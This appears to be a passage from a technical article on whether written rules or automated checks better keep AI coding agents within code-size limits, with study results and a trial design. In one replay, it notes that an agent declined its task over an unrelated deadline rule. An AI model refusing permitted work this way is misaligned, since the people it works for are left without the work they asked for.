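In a later version of *ContextCov*, Sharma compared written instructions with instructions backed by checks. The agent, OpenCode running GPT-5.2, worked on 300 bug reports from 12 Python projects. Each project had an AGENTS.md file that a language model had compiled from the project's existing documentation and settings. The agent had only this file in the first condition. In the second, programs generated from the file checked the agent's work and reported violations, for up to five rounds of correction. In the third, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the work against the file and gave written feedback, also for up to five rounds.

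| Condition | Final code with no violations | Bugs fixed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 seconds |
| Instructions and checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 seconds |
| Instructions and a model's review | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 seconds |

The checks cut the share of tasks with violations from 33% to about 12%, but increased the time taken by 29%. The agent also fixed 13 more bugs than with instructions alone, a statistically significant difference, although most of the gain came from two projects. In Pylint, the number fixed fell from three of six to none.

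The compliance figures are biased toward the checks, because Sharma scored all three conditions with the same programs that had given the feedback. Those programs also made mistakes. People reviewed 384 violations that the programs had reported in the projects' existing code and judged about 83% to be genuine. Such mistakes would be less of a problem for a size limit, because a line count has a clear right answer.

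The experiment doesn't isolate size limits, and Sharma doesn't report results for individual rules. The checks eliminated violations of rules about commands and architecture, and all the remaining violations concerned source code, which is the group a size limit would belong to. Restructuring a function takes more work than choosing a different command, so a size check might also leave a few violations after five rounds. The model's review did poorly, which is a reason to have a program do the counting.

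Hassanzadeh Aliabadi compared a repository with and without a commit check by replaying old tasks in copies of it. In one task, adding a new skill made the skill counts elsewhere in the documentation wrong. Without the check, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left at least one wrong count in each of three runs. With the check, git rejected the first commit, and the message listed the exact lines and the correct number. The agent fixed every count in the two runs it completed. In the third, it declined the task because of an unrelated rule about deadlines.

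A written rule had less effect in another replay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 greatly overestimated how long tasks would take in two of three runs, with or without a rule telling it to give shorter estimates. These samples are tiny, and the repository held mostly personal notes, not software. But a program can calculate the correct skill counts and report exactly what is wrong, as it can for function length.

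### A separate pass to improve the code

A team can let the agent finish and then ask for a cleanup, instead of interrupting it. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) tested the effect of repeated requests. They gave 230 Java files to GPT-5.1 with the instruction "Refactor this code for improved readability", then gave it the result with the same instruction, five times in all. The files came from a teaching collection, had 50 to 200 lines each and were already fairly clean. The model had no tools and didn't see the earlier requests.

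The model split functions without being given a size rule. The average file went from 3.1 methods to about 6, while its code grew from just under 60 lines to about 73. The average code per method therefore fell from roughly 18 lines to 12, counting code outside methods. The first pass left 45% of lines unchanged, the second 76% and the fifth 92%, so most of the restructuring happened in the first two passes. *Your Wish Is My Commit* also found that the first request brought most of the benefit.

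The wording of the request affected what the model changed. When Peitek and colleagues asked for readability "especially with respect to identifier naming", the model kept renaming identifiers in every pass and added few methods. A cleanup request meant to shorten functions should therefore state the limit and list the functions that exceed it, both of which can come from the script's output.

The passes also lengthened the files by about a quarter, so a pass that fixes long functions can push a file over the file-length limit. The model also removed most of the comments inside the code. For the 154 files with usable tests, each pass lowered the share of tests that succeeded by less than one percentage point. The failures typically involved unusual cases, such as empty input, that a quick review could easily miss. It is reasonable to run one pass, then the tests and the size check, and to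 run further passes only if the size check still fails.

### What happened when a check capped one file

The repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied also shows what a hard limit can do over a longer period, in this case a limit on the size of AGENTS.md. Whenever an agent made a mistake that could happen again, the fix became a new written rule or check. Over the first two weeks of the 41-day study, the file grew from 916 words to 3,543. On 18 September 2026, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a commit check that capped the file's size.

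| Day of the study | Words in AGENTS.md | Words in all rule files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 916 | 4,921 |
| 14, before the cap | 3,543 | |
| 14, end of the day | 1,927 | |
| 18 | | 17,366 |
| 20, after a manual cleanup | | 11,877 |
| 41 | 1,435 | 15,122 |

The cap worked on the file it covered, which lost almost half its words that day and was even shorter at the end of the study. But the total length kept rising for another four days, because rules moved into files for particular tasks and folders. A manual cleanup on day 20 reduced the total by merging repeated rules and cutting long explanations. The total then grew again, by 27%.

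Moving the rules may have been reasonable rather than evasive, since an agent loads those other files only when it needs them. Moving code out of a long file can be sensible for the same reason. But this was one person's repository, with no period without a cap for comparison, and words in rule files may not behave like lines of code. Still, the result suggests recording a project's total source lines alongside the length of its longest file. If every file stays under 400 lines while the total grows much faster than the program's features, the limit is probably spreading code across files without reducing it.

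### A three-way trial

A team can measure the effect of its own rule and check by giving an agent the same tasks under three conditions: no size rule, the written rule, and the written rule plus the check. The tasks should come from the team's real work and include several that tend to produce long functions or require changes to old ones. Every session should start from the same commit, with the same model and harness version. The first two conditions should leave out the script, the hooks and any linter length settings, because an agent that finds them in the project may follow them.

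The number of sessions depends on the size of the difference the team wants to detect. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of sessions with a violation in two conditions, and $\bar p$ is their average, each condition needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

sessions. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

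| Sessions with a violation | Sessions needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 60% against 30% | 42 |
| 30% against 5% | 36 |
| 60% against 40% | 97 |
| 30% against 20% | 293 |

Running 20 tasks three times each would give 60 sessions per condition, or 180 in total, which is enough to detect the large differences in the first two rows. If none of the 60 sessions with the check has a violation, the upper bound on the true rate is about 5% by the rule of three. The formula and the bound assume independent sessions, but runs of the same task tend to resemble each other. Running 60 different tasks once each would therefore be better, if the team has that many. If each task costs as much as a *SlopCodeBench* checkpoint did with Claude Opus 5.5, the trial would cost roughly $180 to $750.

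For each session, the team should record:

- the number of functions and files that break the limit, and the length of the longest function
- whether the finished program passes tests that the agent couldn't read
- the cost and the time taken
- the total source lines and the number of functions
- any suppression comments, raised limits or new exceptions, each counted as a violation
- in the third condition, the violations at the first check as well as at the end

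The last figure separates the effect of the rule from the effect of the check. Suppose 36 of the 60 sessions without a rule have a violation, and 18 of the sessions with only the written rule do. If 17 of the sessions with both the rule and the check have a violation when the check first runs, and none do at the end, the rule is responsible for about half of the improvement and the check for the rest. A fourth condition, with the check but no written rule, would test whether the team can delete the rule.

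Correctness is harder to compare with this many sessions. If about 80% of programs pass their tests in each of two conditions, chance alone can produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points. So the team should read the failures and look for code that broke when the agent split it. Someone should also review a sample of the split functions without knowing which condition they came from, because a useful helper and an arbitrary one can have the same line count.

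The trial is worth repeating when the team changes models. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi was able to replay four old failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three of them didn't happen even without their fixes, though each was run only three times. If a new model rarely writes long functions without the rule, the team can drop the rule and keep the check to catch the exceptions.
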